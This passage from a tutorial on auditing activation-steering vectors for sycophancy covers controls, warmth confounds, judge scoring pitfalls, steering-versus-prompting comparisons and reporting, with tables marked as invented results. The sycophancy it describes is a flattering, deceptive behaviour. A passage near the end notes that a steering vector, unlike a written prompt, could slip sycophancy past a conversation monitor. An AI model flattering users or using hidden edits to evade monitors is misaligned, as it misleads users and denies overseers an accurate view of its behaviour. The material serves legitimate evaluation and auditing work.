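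*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found a more uneven effect. Its vector cut agreement by 89% on topics where Llama-3-8B-Instruct had agreed with both of two opposite views, such as preferring cats and preferring dogs. Agreement with correct factual statements started at a similar level but fell by only 14%. At a lower strength, the drop in agreement with correct facts depended on how the prompt was framed, and was 3% in a casual conversation but 30% under a neutral prompt. The developer therefore runs every test in casual, neutral and expert framings.

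The answer format also matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, then changed which letter stood for which answer. Averaged over four models, the steering effect followed the old letters more than the meaning under all five new assignments. On another dataset, it followed the meaning. The paper also tested a published sycophancy vector, which failed to raise the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic. The developer therefore tests with written answers.

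Those answers need careful scoring, because a model can mention the correct answer while abandoning it, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the correct answer is Mars. Aamir and Adil found that searching for the correct answer's wording missed so many such cases that it underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points. Their LLM judge also seemed at first to find no incorrect answers, because the software looked for the word "correct" and found it inside "incorrect". In Luo and colleagues' study, an LLM judge agreed too poorly with three human raters to pass a check set in advance. The developer therefore has people score a sample of answers before trusting the judge with the rest.

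### A target score that passes

The developer chooses the steering strength using one set of questions, then runs the test on 400 new ones. All the full vectors have the same length. The prompted vector has a cosine of 0.62 with warmth, so its component along the warmth direction has 62% of its length. The developer tests that component and the remainder separately.

| Edit (all results invented) | Agrees with the user's false view | Endorses the claim when the user rejects it | Warmth (0–100) |
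|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 41 |
| Prompted vector | 58% | 9% | 68 |
| Random vectors, average of 99 | 23% (highest 34%) | 6% | 40 |
| Shuffled vectors, average of 99 | 24% (highest 55%) | 7% | 43 |
| Warmth part of the prompted vector | 49% | 8% | 66 |
| Prompted vector without its warmth part | 33% | 7% | 45 |
| Dialogue vector | 48% | 7% | 48 |
| Description as a prompt | 71% | 8% | 52 |

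The prompted vector raises agreement by 36 points, well above the pass mark of 25 and more than any random or shuffled vector. It doesn't make the model answer yes to everything, and arithmetic accuracy falls only from 88% to 86%. The vector would have passed if the developer had stopped testing there.

But its warmth part alone raises agreement by 27 points. Replies also become 27 points warmer, compared with 11 points when the model follows the description, so agreement alone doesn't explain the extra warmth.

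### Estimating the share due to warmth

Let $E(w)$ be the effect of the warmth part alone, $E(r)$ the effect of the remainder and $E(w+r)$ the effect of the whole vector. There are two natural estimates of warmth's share:

$$\frac{E(w)}{E(w+r)} = \frac{27}{36} = 75\%, \qquad 1-\frac{E(r)}{E(w+r)} = 1-\frac{11}{36} = 69\%.$$

One measures the effect of warmth alone, and the other measures how much effect the vector loses without warmth. They would be equal if the effects of warmth and the rest of the vector simply added up. Here they are nearly equal, and both are above the limit of one half.

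If the effects interact strongly, a single share may not be meaningful. Suppose each part alone raised agreement by only 8 points, but the two together raised it by 36. Warmth's share would be 22% if measured alone and 78% if measured by adding it to the other part. If each part alone raised agreement by 30 points, nearly the full effect, the estimates would be 83% and 17%. In both cases, the developer should report both figures rather than average them.

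With 400 questions, and treating the percentages as independent, the estimate of 75% has a margin of sampling error of about 17 points either way. The estimate would also be too high if the people who wrote the warm corrections softened them until they sounded like agreement, which would contaminate the warmth vector. The calculation accounts only for the confound the developer thought of.

### Does the vector do better than a prompt?

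In the invented results, the description works better as a prompt than as a vector. This matches Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the prompting condition, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. An LLM judge then gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

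$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. Prompting averaged 0.894, the mean difference 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. The mean difference was nevertheless the best of the methods at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.942.

The concepts in AxBench came from automatic labels for SAE features, which describe particular words and topics more often than abstract traits. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested persona traits as well, averaging results for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They trained an edit to reproduce the activations of a prompted model. It acts at every layer, and its strength varies from token to token. The trait scores below run from 0 to 100, with each edit's strength adjusted so that answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

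| Test | Prompt | Mean difference | Edit trained to copy prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.871 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

Activation edits can therefore match or beat prompting, but the plain mean difference used for a persona vector did far worse in all five tests. An edit that copies a prompted model will also copy any misreading of the description.

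Results from other comparisons are more mixed. Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting for personality traits. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), prompting was best when models compared things by kind, but not when they compared them by size. Uneven tuning can also bias a comparison. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines, tries 20 strengths for each feature, while a prompt has no strength to tune. A fair comparison would also try several prompts.

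If a prompt follows the description better than a vector does, the developer needs another reason to use the vector. One possible reason is resistance to users who try to override instructions. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors that still scored lower than prompting at adding concepts to Gemma-3-27B's answers (1.269 against 1.547). But when users told the model to ignore its system prompt, a vector for suppressing unwanted behaviour scored 0.734, and an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275.

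The developer in this audit has a different reason for using a vector, which adds no written instruction to the conversation. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could flag a written instruction to be sycophantic without recognising sycophancy in the replies.

### Decide and report

The prompted vector fails because warmth accounts for more than half of its effect. The developer could balance warmth in the examples and extract the vector again, or keep the current vector under a narrower name, such as "warm agreement".

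The dialogue vector has a smaller effect but matches the description more closely. It raises agreement by 26 points and warmth by 7. On its own, the vector's warmth component adds only 3 points of agreement, and removing it leaves 22 of the 26, so warmth accounts for 12% to 15% of the increase in agreement. The developer keeps the vector provisionally but will repeat the test on new questions before using it, because 26 is so close to the pass mark of 25.

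The report fits on one page and covers the vector that failed as well.

| Heading | Entry for the dialogue vector (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the vector makes this model agree more often with false views that the user states. |
| Examples | Six people wrote 200 pairs of dialogues from the description alone. Activations are averages over the answers at one layer. |
| Controls | Agreement rose from 22% to 48%. The best of 99 random vectors reached 34%, and the description as a prompt reached 71%. Warmth's share is 12% to 15%. A vector from prompted examples reached 58% but failed on warmth. |
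| Side effects | Warmth rose by 7 points out of 100. Endorsement of claims that the user rejects rose by 1 point, and arithmetic accuracy fell by 1 point. |
| Range of inputs | 400 English questions about general knowledge, one user message each, in three framings. |
| Remaining doubts | The result is close to the pass mark. The developer hasn't tested long conversations, other languages, repeated objections or confounds other than warmth. |

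The range of test inputs needs as much care as the scores. Aamir and Adil found that "Are you sure?" made Qwen abandon correct answers more often than an emotional appeal did (50% against 38%), while the emotional appeal had the larger effect on Llama (52% against 38%). A claim about "pressure from users" is too broad if the developer tested only one kind.

### Which checks need access to the model?

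An outside auditor often can't see a model's activations but can still do much of this work. The table shows what each check requires.

| Access needed | Checks |
|---|---|
| Activations | Extracting vectors, comparing their directions, shuffling labels, removing the warmth part, reading a vector's contents |
| Someone who can apply edits, then only the outputs | Target and neighbouring behaviours, random and confound-only vectors, side effects, changes of framing |
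| Only the ability to send prompts and read replies | The unsteered model, the description as a prompt |
| Only the texts | Whether the examples match the description, whether a judge agrees with people |

For the checks in the second row, the company could run each edit under a code name and send the auditor the answers. The auditor would score them without knowing which came from the real vector, which from a random one and which from warmth alone. The auditor would still have to trust the company to apply the edits as labelled. Some unedited answers, and some from a vector with a known, obvious effect such as replying in French, would help catch mistakes.
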